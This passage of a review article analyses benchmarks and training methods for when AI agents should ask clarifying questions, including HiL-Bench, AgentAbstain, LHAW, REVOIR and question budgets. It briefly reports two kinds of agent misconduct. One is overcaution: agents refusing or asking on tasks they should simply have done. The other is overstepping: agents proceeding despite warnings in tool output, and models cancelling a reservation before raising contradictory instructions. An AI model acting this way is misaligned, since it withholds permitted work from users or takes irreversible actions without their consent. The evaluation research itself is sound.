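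The choice between the two methods can change a score a lot. Take two tasks with four gaps each, and a model that asks four perfect questions on one and none on the other. Scored task by task, it gets 100% and 0%, an average of 50%. With pooling, its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%, so its Ask-F1 is 67%. Pooling gives a higher score to a model that sometimes fails to ask at all, because a task without questions doesn't lower its precision. This may be why GPT-5.3-Codex, which asked about one question per database task, has a precision of 25% in one version of the table and 55% in the other, with almost the same recall. Anyone who compares an Ask-F1 from HiL-Bench with one from another benchmark needs to know which method each one used.

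### Training a model on its questions

Elfeki and colleagues also used the register to train Qwen3 32B by reinforcement learning. Each question that targeted a registered gap added 0.3 to the reward, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1. At the end of the task, the model received a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had found, but no reward for solving the task.

These rewards favour asking. In a task with four gaps, a hit adds 0.3 plus 0.25 for the extra coverage, and a miss subtracts 0.1, so a question raises the expected score if its chance of hitting exceeds about 15%. A task giver who has to answer the questions might well set a higher threshold.

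The researchers trained separately on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks and tested on 30 others of each kind. On database tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% and the solve rate from 11% to 24%. On software tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 4% to 21% and the solve rate from 1% to 7%. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other, though less. Training on software alone raised Ask-F1 on database tasks to about 30%.

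The solve rates rest on few cases. One task out of 30 is 3.3%, so a solve rate of 1% cannot be a share of 30 tasks. All four solve rates match whole numbers of solved runs out of 90 (10, 22, 1 and 6), which suggests that the researchers counted each of the three attempts at a task separately. If so, the gain on software was from one successful run to six.

The paper concludes from the transfer between domains that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone. A simpler explanation fits equally well, which is that the model may have learned to ask roughly four specific questions on every task. That habit would have earned reward in both domains because every training and test task contained three to five gaps. Running the trained model on the original, complete versions of the tasks would distinguish these explanations, because a model with the habit would still ask roughly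 four questions.

### Questions that the register does not list

A question counts as needless if it doesn't address a gap in the register, which lists only what the annotators removed or altered. Suppose the shop owner's request for an average order value were in such a benchmark, with the treatment of refunds as its one registered gap. A model that asked about refunds and also whether the prices include VAT would get "irrelevant question" in reply to the VAT question. Its precision would drop to 50% and its Ask-F1 to 67%, even though a careful accountant might have asked the same question.

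One argument for the register is that at least one model had to be able to solve each task once given the registered answers, so no other question was necessary for passing the tests. But the tests check only part of what a task giver may care about. A person might want the model to confirm before changing a file that other people use, even if its guess would have been right.

The answering tool also makes some errors by its own standard. According to human labels, 97% of the questions it accepted targeted the gap. It accepted 91% of the questions that did, and the valid questions it rejected counted against both the model's precision and its recall. The validation could not detect sensible questions outside the register, because the human labellers also judged relevance to the registered gaps.

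The tool also matches each question to at most one gap. A model that combines two queries in one message gets only one answer, so the benchmark rewards sending them separately, though many task givers would prefer a single list. Ask-F1 also gives every question the same weight, whether the answer is a quick yes or takes an afternoon to find out. Other experiments try to account for that difference.

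A further limitation is that every task contains gaps. Without gaps, recall would be zero divided by zero, so Ask-F1 would be undefined. HiL-Bench therefore measures whether a model asks the right questions when information is missing, but not whether it asks needless ones when the task is complete. Ambig-SWE included complete requests and found that one model asked questions about nearly all of them. HiL-Bench already has full-information runs, so with little extra work the researchers could give models the answering tool in those runs and report the number of questions separately.

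### How the choice of tasks enlarges the benefit

The rule that models must almost never succeed without asking also affects how much the questions appear to help. Suppose we collect 100 incomplete requests from ordinary work. In 60 of them the model's usual guess is right, and it solves 54 of these whether or not it asks. In the other 40 it cannot guess, and it solves none without asking, 20 when it may ask, and 36 with full information.

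Over all 100 requests, permission to ask raises the score from 54% to 74%, a gain of 20 points. HiL-Bench's rule would exclude the 60 requests that the model can handle by guessing. On the remaining 40, asking raises the score from 0% to 50%, a gain two and a half times as large from the same model asking the same questions.

Recovery in this example is 20 out of 36, or 56%, for both the full collection and the selected one, because the guessable requests add nothing to the 20 or the 36. Recovery is therefore better than the gain in points for comparing benchmarks with different selection rules. However, it assumes that questions do no harm on the guessable requests, and it ignores the workload. Each question on those 60 requests takes up the owner's time without improving the result, so a benchmark that leaves them out will underestimate how much of that time a model that asks a lot takes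 up.

Unclear requests that a model can complete by guessing are probably common. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half of the shortened issues in *Ask or Assume?* without asking anything. HiL-Bench excludes such tasks for a good reason, since a lucky guess would otherwise earn the same score as a well-placed question. Its results apply to work in which guessing almost never succeeds. A manager deciding whether to let an agent ask questions would also need to know how much of the firm's work fits that description.

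Selecting tasks by model results also introduces luck. Some tasks will have entered the benchmark because the reference models happened to fail them without questions, or because one model happened to do well with full information. If the researchers reuse those runs for the published scores, the no-question score will be slightly too low and the full-information score slightly too high. Fresh runs would remove this bias.

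### Pairs of tasks, with and without a reason to stop

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, built a benchmark that does count needless hesitation. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, where agents handle things like travel bookings, files and payments. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other task differs by a single change to the request, the tools or the data, which gives the agent a reason to hold back. That reason may be a missing detail, an ambiguous instruction, conflicting constraints, a broken tool or a danger that appears only during the work.

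The agent holds back correctly if it refuses or asks for clarification without having taken the action in question. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts scores 0%, and so does one that always asks or refuses. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability p passes a pair with probability p × (1 − p), which is at most 25%.

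| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Mean of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 have almost the same paired accuracy, but Gemini lost points by acting too readily and Claude by holding back too readily. A test with only tasks that have gaps would have ranked Claude well ahead and would not have shown that it failed almost a quarter of the tasks it should simply have done. Some of those failures may be execution mistakes, because operational tasks also require correct tool calls.

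The benchmark is limited as a test of whether asking improves the work. A refusal earns the same credit as a good question, and nobody answers the agent's questions, so it never goes on to finish the task. The benchmark can also pass a vague request for clarification that HiL-Bench would reject. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge the agents' replies, and its verdict alone decided the result for the half of the pairs that ask only for information. They generated the tasks automatically, though three people who each reviewed a sample of 100 pairs rated between 94% and 98% of them as well designed.

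This design would be easy to apply to HiL-Bench, because every task there is an altered version of a complete original. An experimenter could pair each original with its altered version, make the answering tool available in both, and compare how many questions the model asks when four things are missing with how many it asks when nothing is.

AgentAbstain also records whether the agent held back in time, which Ask-F1 ignores. When the reason to stop appeared during the task, 74% of the agents that failed to hold back had already seen it in a tool's output and carried on. In one task, the instructions for rebooking a flight contradicted each other, and seven models cancelled the existing reservation before raising the problem. HiL-Bench would give full credit for a question asked that late if it matched an entry in the register.

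## A price for each question, and the right moment to ask, in long tasks

To decide whether to ask a question, a model must weigh the value of the answer against the price of asking, which HiL-Bench's score does not account for. The usual rule is to ask when the expected result with the answer, minus the price of the question, is better than the expected result of acting now. The expected improvement before subtracting the price is called the value of information.

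Suppose the model thinks there is a 70% chance that the shop owner wants refunded orders left out of the average and a 30% chance that she wants them included. A correct figure scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0. If the model acts on the likelier reading, its expected score is 0.7. If it asks and the owner answers, its expected score is 1 before subtracting the price of the question, so the answer is worth 0.3. At a price of 0.2 points, asking yields 0.8, so the model should ask. At a price of 0.4, asking yields 0.6, so the model should act on the likelier reading without asking.

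A wrong figure may also do harm, for instance if the owner sends it to her bank. If a wrong figure is worth −1, acting now yields 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and asking is better at both prices. In general, a question with a complete answer is worth asking if its price is below (1 − p) × (1 + h), where p is the chance that the model's best guess is right and h is the harm from a wrong result.

| Case | Act now | Ask at a price of 0.2 | Ask at a price of 0.4 |
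|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result worth 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Wrong result worth −1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Wrong result worth 0, and the model does the work correctly only 60% of the time | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The last row describes a weaker model with the same doubt about the refunds. It would waste many of the answers it got, so an answer is worth only 0.18 to it, and it should not ask even at the lower price.

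Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied this reasoning to software that offers help unasked. His test system, LookOut, was an email assistant that decided when to help its user schedule a meeting. It could act, do nothing or open a dialogue to ask. Suppose that help is worth 1 to a user who wants it and −1 to one who doesn't, and that asking a question subtracts 0.2. The assistant should do nothing if the chance that the user wants help is below 20%, act if it is above 80%, and ask in between.

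### LHAW: what a question is worth in a long task

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI measured how much asking questions improves results on long tasks, in which an agent may take hundreds of steps. They started from tasks with complete instructions on which leading models did reasonably well. The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, in which agents use outside tools and data services; TheAgentCompany, in which they work in a simulated software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, the source of HiL-Bench's software tasks.

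Gemini 3 Flash then split each request into single pieces of information of four kinds: goals (what to produce), constraints (rules or thresholds), inputs (files or sources) and context (background knowledge, such as which team "the team" means). It rated how badly the task would fail without each piece and how easily an agent could guess it, and deleted one or two of the important ones. For example, one request asked for each employee's total earnings, calculated from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The altered version still names both files and the output columns but doesn't mention any calculation.

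The researchers sorted the variants by running agents on them. Every run failed in 121 of the 285 variants, results varied in 94, and agents reliably succeeded despite the deletion in 70. About a quarter of LHAW therefore consists of requests that an agent can complete by guessing, which HiL-Bench excludes. The researchers removed variants in which the deletion had produced a different but valid task, as when a request for users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users.

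In the question condition, GPT-4.1 played the task giver and answered only questions about the deleted pieces. The agents' prompt included a warning that the task might be missing critical information. A variant counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds. The results below are for the 100 MCP-Atlas variants, each from a different task. The question totals are the published number of runs with questions multiplied by the average number of questions per such run.

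| Model | Full information | No questions | Questions | Recovery | Questions asked in 300 runs | Points gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 58% | about 207 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 55% | about 484 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 48% | about 162 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 67% | 186 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 43% | about 139 | 0.15 |

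Nearly all of the gain came from variants that agents could not solve by guessing. On those, Opus 4.5 rose from 14% to 70% and GPT-5.2 from 14% to 76%. On the 20 variants they could solve by guessing, the average change across the five models was zero. GPT-5.2, which asked in almost every run, fell from 95% to 85% on these, but that is a difference of only two variants and may be chance.

Questions helped less on the other two benchmarks. Averaged over the models, success rose from 30% to 37% on TheAgentCompany and from 73% to 79% on SWE-Bench Pro, where GPT-5.2 accounted for most of the gain. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on SWE-Bench Pro, yet its average checkpoint score, which counts partial progress, rose by 7 points when it was allowed to ask. Evidently, something other than answers can change these scores by several points.

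### Gain per question is an average

The last column of the table shows what Pu and colleagues call gain per question, the rise in the success rate divided by the number of questions. GPT-5.2 asked the simulated user about 15 questions for each extra variant it solved, and the other models asked six or seven. In a summary for Scale's website, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) conclude that the strongest agents are those that get the most value from each interaction.

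The rule for asking doesn't support this conclusion, because under that rule an agent should keep asking while the next question is worth more than its price, whatever the earlier questions were worth on average. An agent that asks one excellent question and then guesses at three other gaps has a high gain per question but a poor result. In LHAW, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question, 0.24, on TheAgentCompany, where it asked in 18% of runs and solved about four more variants out of 85.

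The measure also depends on how many variants and runs the experiment includes. On MCP-Atlas, the published values match the gain in percentage points divided by the total number of questions in all runs. If the model behaved the same way on twice as many variants, the gain in points would stay the same but the gain per question would halve, because the number of questions would double. Running each variant six times instead of three would have roughly the same effect.

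One call to the question tool counts as one question even if it contains several. A language model reviewing the exchanges found fault with how GPT-5.2 asked its questions in 97% of the runs in which it asked any, mostly because it bundled several into one message. The task giver therefore had more questions to answer than were counted.

### How the wording of the price changes the result

Pu and colleagues added one of three notes about the user to the agent's instructions, rather than setting a numerical penalty for each question. The "supervisor" sits with the agent, waiting to answer, and the note ends with an order not to guess. The "standard" user is working on other things but available. The "executive" is very busy, and the agent may interrupt only if going ahead would lead to a factual failure. They tested each note in 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, using only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

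Sonnet 4.5 adapted how often it asked questions to the user and the task. It asked 0.99 questions per run when the supervisor was available and the missing information was essential, and 0.22 when the executive was busy and the agent could guess. Across all the variants, however, the executive note also suppressed useful questions, and the checkpoint score gained 16.7 points with the note and 23.3 without it.

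We can add a price for each question afterwards, using the published figures. In the next table, we count a fully completed run as 100 points and subtract the price of the questions from the gain, assuming that the checkpoint score is an average over the 300 runs.

| Note about the user | Questions | Gain, questions free | Net gain at 0.05 each | Net gain at 0.2 each | Net gain at 0.4 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
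| Supervisor | 266 | 25.6 | 21.2 | 7.9 | −9.9 |
| Standard | 241 | 23.8 | 19.8 | 7.7 | −8.3 |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 | 20.2 | 10.9 | −1.5 |
| Executive | 124 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |

The supervisor note is best when the price per question is near zero, no note is best at a price of 0.2, and the executive note is best at 0.4. Gain per question doesn't show how the ranking changes with price, because it is 0.13 both with no note and with the executive note.

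The wording of the note can therefore change a model's rank. With no note, Sonnet 4.5 had a checkpoint score of 62.6% in the question condition, just ahead of GPT-5.2 at 62.5% and Gemini 3 Flash at 62.0%. With the executive note it scored 56.0%, which is lower than the other four models scored without the note. Those models' scores would change with the note too, each in its own way. GPT-5.2 might drop many needless questions without lowering its score, while Flash, which asks in fewer than half of its runs, might drop the few questions it needs. Nobody has run this comparison, but in Ambig-SWE stronger prompts moved different models in opposite directions.

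Subtracting a fixed penalty for each question after the runs can also change the models' ranking, but readers can see how it does so. GPT-5.2 solved the second-largest number of MCP-Atlas variants, yet it ranks last if each solved variant adds 1 point and each question subtracts 0.03. An experimenter can publish the scores at several penalties and let readers choose the one that fits their own work. If the prompt instead contains a sentence such as "the user is very busy", each model has to estimate the penalty itself, and the score then also measures how well that estimate matches the experimenter's.

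### What happens when the answer comes late

The value of an answer also depends on how much work the agent has already done. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this on 84 of the LHAW variants in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They removed the question tool, so differences in the agents' ability to notice gaps did not affect the results. Instead, they supplied the missing information themselves, in a message written as if the user had just remembered it. They sent it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model had needed with complete instructions. With the full-information and no-question conditions, this made seven conditions, which three or four models completed three times each, for more than 6,000 runs.

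Gulati and colleagues expected the value of an answer to shrink as an agent commits itself:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information. An agent that has misunderstood the goal has wasted nearly all its work, while one that lacks a file name may still have done useful work. The paper therefore predicted that goal information would lose its value quickly and input information slowly. The bound assumes an agent can't undo its work, which is true of a sent email but not of most edits to code.

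The table gives the share of variant and model pairs with at least one success in three runs.

| Missing information | No answer | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Constraint, MCP-Atlas | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
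| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

As predicted, goal information on MCP-Atlas helped much more when it came early. Supplying it 10% of the way through a task closed 95% of the gap to full information, while supplying it at 30% closed only 25%. These tasks take between 6 and 20 actions, so the 10% point usually falls right after the first action. A misunderstood goal therefore hurt performance within the first few steps.

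The evidence that input information keeps its value until about halfway through the task is weaker than Gulati and colleagues' summary suggests. On MCP-Atlas, the success rate was 0.36 (10 out of 28 pairs) when the answer came at the 30% and 50% points. It was 0.33 without any answer, which fits 10 out of 30, as that condition includes a few extra pairs. The answer had therefore lost most of its value by the 30% point, much like an answer about the goal.

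On SWE-Bench Pro, all three kinds of information stayed useful for much longer. An answer at the 90% point still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71 when the goal was missing and from 0.63 to 0.75 when the input was missing. This contradicts the paper's claim that any clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no clarification. One likely reason the information stayed useful is that an agent can rewrite code when it learns what the user wanted. Another is that in some of these tasks the full-information run took a single action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which flattens the curve.

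The kind of task thus seems to matter at least as much as the kind of information. The other evidence is too limited to answer the question. Context information had only 5 pairs on MCP-Atlas and 12 on SWE-Bench Pro. TheAgentCompany's tasks were so hard that agents with full information succeeded on at most 29% of pairs. When the goal was missing, its success rates at all five points were within four percentage points of the rate without an answer.

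Delay also wastes work. On TheAgentCompany, the share of the agent's actions before the message that were missing from the full-information run rose from zero when the message came at the 10% point to 22% when it came at the 90% point. Gulati and colleagues treat this share as an upper limit on wasted work, because an action that looks wasted may have taught the agent something about the files.

They also let three models ask freely in 100 sessions each on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When LHAW ran the same models on this benchmark, they asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of runs, respectively. The tasks overlap only partly, but the most likely cause of the difference is again the prompt's wording, since LHAW's prompt included a warning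 that information might be missing.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks within the best window. But they compare questions asked on TheAgentCompany with curves pooled from all three benchmarks, and TheAgentCompany itself showed no reliable effect of timing on missing goals. Simply telling models to ask earlier would also have a drawback, since on HiL-Bench, Opus 4.6 missed most of the gaps in database tasks unless it could inspect the database first. Reading files commits an agent to very little, so it can explore first and still ask before it starts to build or change anything.

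### An assistant that calculates both values

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that works out the rule before each reply and needs no training. In the version for ambiguous questions, a language model writes five guesses about what the user means and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far.

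To estimate the value of acting now, REVOIR drafts an answer, scores it against each of the five guesses and takes the weighted average. To estimate the value of asking, it drafts five questions. For each question, it simulates how a user with each of the five intentions would reply, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores it. The value of asking a question is the weighted average of these new scores minus the price of the question and the reply. REVOIR asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the value of acting now.

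The price depends on the length of the messages, which deals with LHAW's problem of bundled questions:

price = max(0, words read − R) / R + max(0, words written − W) / W

R and W are the numbers of words the user is willing to read and write in one message. With R = 100 and W = 50, a 130-word question that needs a 60-word reply has a price of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. A ten-word question with a one-word reply has a price of zero, and so do ten of them in a row. This price limits long messages but not frequent ones, so for a user who loses a minute to each message, it would also need a fixed amount per message.

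Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, which consists of ambiguous factual questions. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 1. They compared REVOIR with ReAct, a common method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting and decides for itself when to ask. The results below are for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, in conversations that end with the assistant's answer.

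| Method | Questions per conversation | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no questions | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, 100 words to read and 50 to write | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, 400 words to read and 200 to write | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| ReAct, majority of 20 attempts | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| Model given the correct answer to rephrase | 0 | 0.619 |

With the tight word limits, REVOIR came close to ReAct's correctness with half the questions. Looser limits added 3.6 questions per conversation and 1.6 points of correctness, or about 0.4 points per extra question. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty from correctness for each question and picked each method's best setting. REVOIR scored highest once the penalty exceeded 0.8 points per question. With no penalty, taking the majority of many ReAct attempts is better.

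In another version of the test, the user can correct a wrong answer, so the assistant can learn what the user wants by answering as well as by asking. REVOIR counts this information in the value of acting, and it was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct it. But the simulated user has a clear goal and checks every answer against it. A real user, like the shop owner with her £50, may miss an error and not correct it. For tasks where errors are hard to see, REVOIR's estimate would make the assistant ask too little.

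The second test, ADAPT, involves household tasks such as making breakfast for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With Llama 3.1 70B and example users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, about six points more than an assistant that always asks. It also beat a model trained to ask, which satisfied 44%, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Each question lowered the score by only 0.0005 of a perfect score, so the penalty had almost no influence. REVOIR asked less because it estimated that most further questions would not improve the plan. It asked all its questions before acting, so the test can't show whether it would choose a good moment to ask during the work.

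REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, which can lead to the wrong choice when a task has several gaps. Suppose a task has two gaps, the model has a 50% chance of guessing each correctly, and the result is worth 1 only if both are right. Acting now has an expected value of 0.25. At a price of 0.3 per question, asking one question gives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so a rule that looks one question ahead would have the model act without asking. Asking both questions would give 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. HiL-Bench tasks are an extreme case because they have more gaps. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list the short horizon as a limitation, along with the lack of tests on real users.

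### Turning the price into a training reward

REVOIR needs many model calls before each reply. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, instead trained a model to decide by itself when to ask. Their method, CIGAsk, uses reinforcement learning on small open models, mainly Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The main data set, PACIFIC, consists of questions about financial tables, and 16% of the questions are ambiguous. For example, a question about an amount may leave out the year when the table lists two.

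The reward has three parts. One is the overlap between the final answer and the correct one, scored from 0 to 1. Another rewards each question by how much the reply helped. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward for the question is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, clipped and multiplied by 0.3. A question that gets the user to supply the missing year adds up to 0.6, and a reply that makes the correct answer less likely subtracts up to 0.15.

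The remaining part depends on whether the request was ambiguous, as recorded in the data set.

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

This penalty works like a price, but it applies once per conversation, so a second needless question adds nothing to it. If the model puts the chance that a request is ambiguous at b, asking earns 0.6b − 0.3 on average and not asking earns −0.3b, so on this part of the score alone, asking is better when b exceeds one third. The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the bonus, so changing 0.3 to 0.5 would only give this part more weight relative to the other two. The table gives zero for not asking about a clear request. If it gave +0.3, the threshold would be one half, so the zero makes the model more willing to ask.

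On the 1,952 test questions from PACIFIC, the trained model had an overlap score of 0.795. The same model after ordinary training on examples scored 0.581 and never asked a question. The trained model asked questions on about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Clear requests are far more common, so if the test set has the same 16% share of ambiguous requests, the request was clear in roughly 60% of the conversations in which the model asked. A task giver would notice these unnecessary questions much more than the model's high rate of asking about ambiguous requests.

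Li and colleagues also removed parts of the reward. Without the bonus and penalty, the model asked about only 17% of the ambiguous requests and 4% of the clear ones, and the score fell to 0.736. With the bonus but without the reward for useful replies, it still asked about 76% of the ambiguous requests, but its answers after asking were worse. So the model learned when to ask mainly from the labels, and the reward for useful replies improved what it asked.

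The effect of the size of the bonus is harder to interpret. The score was 0.702 with a bonus of 0.1, 0.795 with 0.3 and 0.703 with 0.5. Bonuses of 0.1 and 0.5 both did worse than no bonus, which is difficult to explain unless scores vary by several points between training runs. Li and colleagues trained each version once, and they compared the settings on the same questions they used for the main result, so 0.795 may be somewhat too high.

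The same reward also produced different habits in different models. When Li and colleagues trained Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, it asked a question on about 81% of the ambiguous requests and 3% of the clear ones. By the same calculation, more than 80% of the conversations in which it asked a question involved ambiguous requests, compared with about 40% for Qwen. Both models were trained with a penalty of 0.3 for a needless question, so reporting only the penalty does not tell the task giver how many needless questions to expect.

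## Question budgets and the cost of the user's attention

Under a penalty, the model still decides how many questions the task giver has to answer. A question budget caps the number in advance for each task. The shop owner can tell the model that she will answer at most two questions about her spreadsheet, but both could be useless. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses separate measures for how often an agent asks and how much each question demands of the user.

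### What counts against the budget

τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench simulate customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. The agent uses software tools to change orders, rebook flights or repair phone service, while a language model plays the customer. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent buys a product for a shopper who has not mentioned all of his requirements.

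A message uses up one question from the budget if it asks the user for anything optional, such as a preference, a confirmation the agent could do without, or a reaction to a suggestion. Requests that the company's written policy requires don't count, such as checking a customer's identity or getting her consent before cancelling a booking. A message that contains both kinds of request counts. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, classifies the messages. Two people who labelled 100 of them agreed with each other on 90, and with the model on 91 on average.

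The agent's instructions state the limit. Once the agent reaches it, the software blocks any further optional questions and tells the agent to continue with the information it has, using policy defaults and its own judgement. An agent that keeps asking gets a stock refusal. If it still persists, the software replaces its message with a statement that it cannot make further progress. With three GPT models, this happened in 6.2% of τ-bench sessions at a limit of one question and in 2.6% at a limit of three. Part of the loss under a tight budget therefore comes from agents that fail to carry on without an answer, which a better-designed agent might avoid.

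### The price of a question

A plain count treats a necessary question and a pointless one alike. Zhang and colleagues add a charge for reading effort and a charge for avoidability:

cost of a question = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here r is how easy the message is to read and answer, from 0 to 20, and v is how useful the answer looks at the time of asking, from 0 to 10. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores both. To score v, it gets the conversation up to the question, but not the reply or the outcome. v is high only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent's tools can't find it, the task depends on it, and the user can supply it. Each question adds between 1 and 3 units to the session's attention cost.

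Suppose a customer with a single order on file asks for an exchange. One agent asks whether she means that order. The message is easy to read, so r might be 16, but the agent could have looked up the answer, so v might be 2. The question uses 1 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 units. Another agent looks up the order, sees that the larger size she wants is out of stock, and asks whether she would take a different colour. If r is again 16 and v is 8, this question uses 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units.

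One unit is the cost of a perfectly clear question that only the user can answer. This unit has no equivalent in minutes, so we can't add it to the working time and review time in GDPval's formula.

### What the limits saved and what they lost

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-6 Astra, on 382 tasks with three attempts each. GPT-5.5 played the user, who opened with a short statement of the goal and gave details only when asked. The reward is the benchmark's score, shown here on a scale of 0 to 100, and the figures give equal weight to retail, airline, telecom and WebShop tasks. The costs below for limits of one and two are calculated from the published percentage savings.

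| Limit | Questions per session | Attention cost, units | Reward | Share of unlimited reward | Share of the gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 0 | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |
| One | 0.84 | 1.19 | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| Two | 1.45 | 2.13 | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| Three | 1.90 | 2.84 | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| No limit | 2.84 | 4.42 | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

The limits cut attention cost by 73%, 52% and 36% while keeping 86% to 94% of the reward from unlimited asking. An agent that never asks already keeps 72%, so a limit of one question gives up about half of what asking adds. This share of the gain resembles recovery, but its ceiling is unlimited asking, not full information, so it can't show how much the agents would have gained from complete instructions.

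The savings also depend on the exemption for required requests. With no limit, users answered 3.44 required requests per session and 2.84 optional ones. If each required request also counts as one unit, the savings fall to 38%, 27% and 17%. A customer probably doesn't care whether a question came from company policy or the agent's own doubt, but only the second kind is evidence about the agent's judgement.

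### The break-even value of attention

Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how much reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost. The break-even value is the reward lost divided by the cost saved. For a limit of three it is

(49.4 − 46.6) / (4.42 − 2.84) = 2.8 / 1.58 ≈ 1.8 reward points per unit.

For a limit of one question, the break-even loss is 7.1 / 3.23, or about 2.2 points of reward per unit of the user's attention saved. Zhang and colleagues put reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so they report 0.018 for a limit of three and 0.022 for a limit of one. A user who would give up more reward than that to save a unit of attention does better with the limit than with unlimited questions.

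Over 100 sessions, a limit of three questions spares the user about 94 questions and loses 2.8 tasks' worth of reward, or one task for every 34 questions. No limit is better for anyone who would rather answer 34 questions than have one more task fail.

These break-even values compare each limit only with unlimited asking, but choosing among the limits requires the gain from each step up. Raising the limit from zero questions to one adds 5.8 points per unit of extra cost. Raising it from one to two adds 3.3, from two to three adds 1.7, and from three to no limit adds 1.8. By the value-of-information rule, a user who values a unit at 2.5 points should therefore allow two questions, and a user who values it at 4 points should allow one. If the user values a unit at more than 5.8 points, the agent should not ask at all. Zhang and colleagues left out the option of not asking when they listed the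 best setting for each model. They recommend one question for every model at 10 points per unit, although asking nothing would score higher for the average model.

The average also hides large differences between models. The table gives the break-even value of a limit of three for five of them.

| Model | Reward, no questions | Reward, limit of three | Reward, no limit | Cost, limit of three | Cost, no limit | Break-even, points per unit |
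|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.5 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 2.56 | 2.95 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0 | 44.8 | 48.9 | 3.59 | 6.72 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.4 | 49.2 | 57.0 | 3.60 | 7.75 | 1.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 36.3 | 62.3 | 66.0 | 2.82 | 4.08 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.5 | 49.5 | 53.4 | 3.10 | 4.29 | 3.3 |

GPT-6 Astra lost almost nothing, because it seldom needed more than three questions. The number of questions a model asked did not predict how much it gained. On the telecom tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions per session without a limit and gained 31.9 points over not asking, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5.

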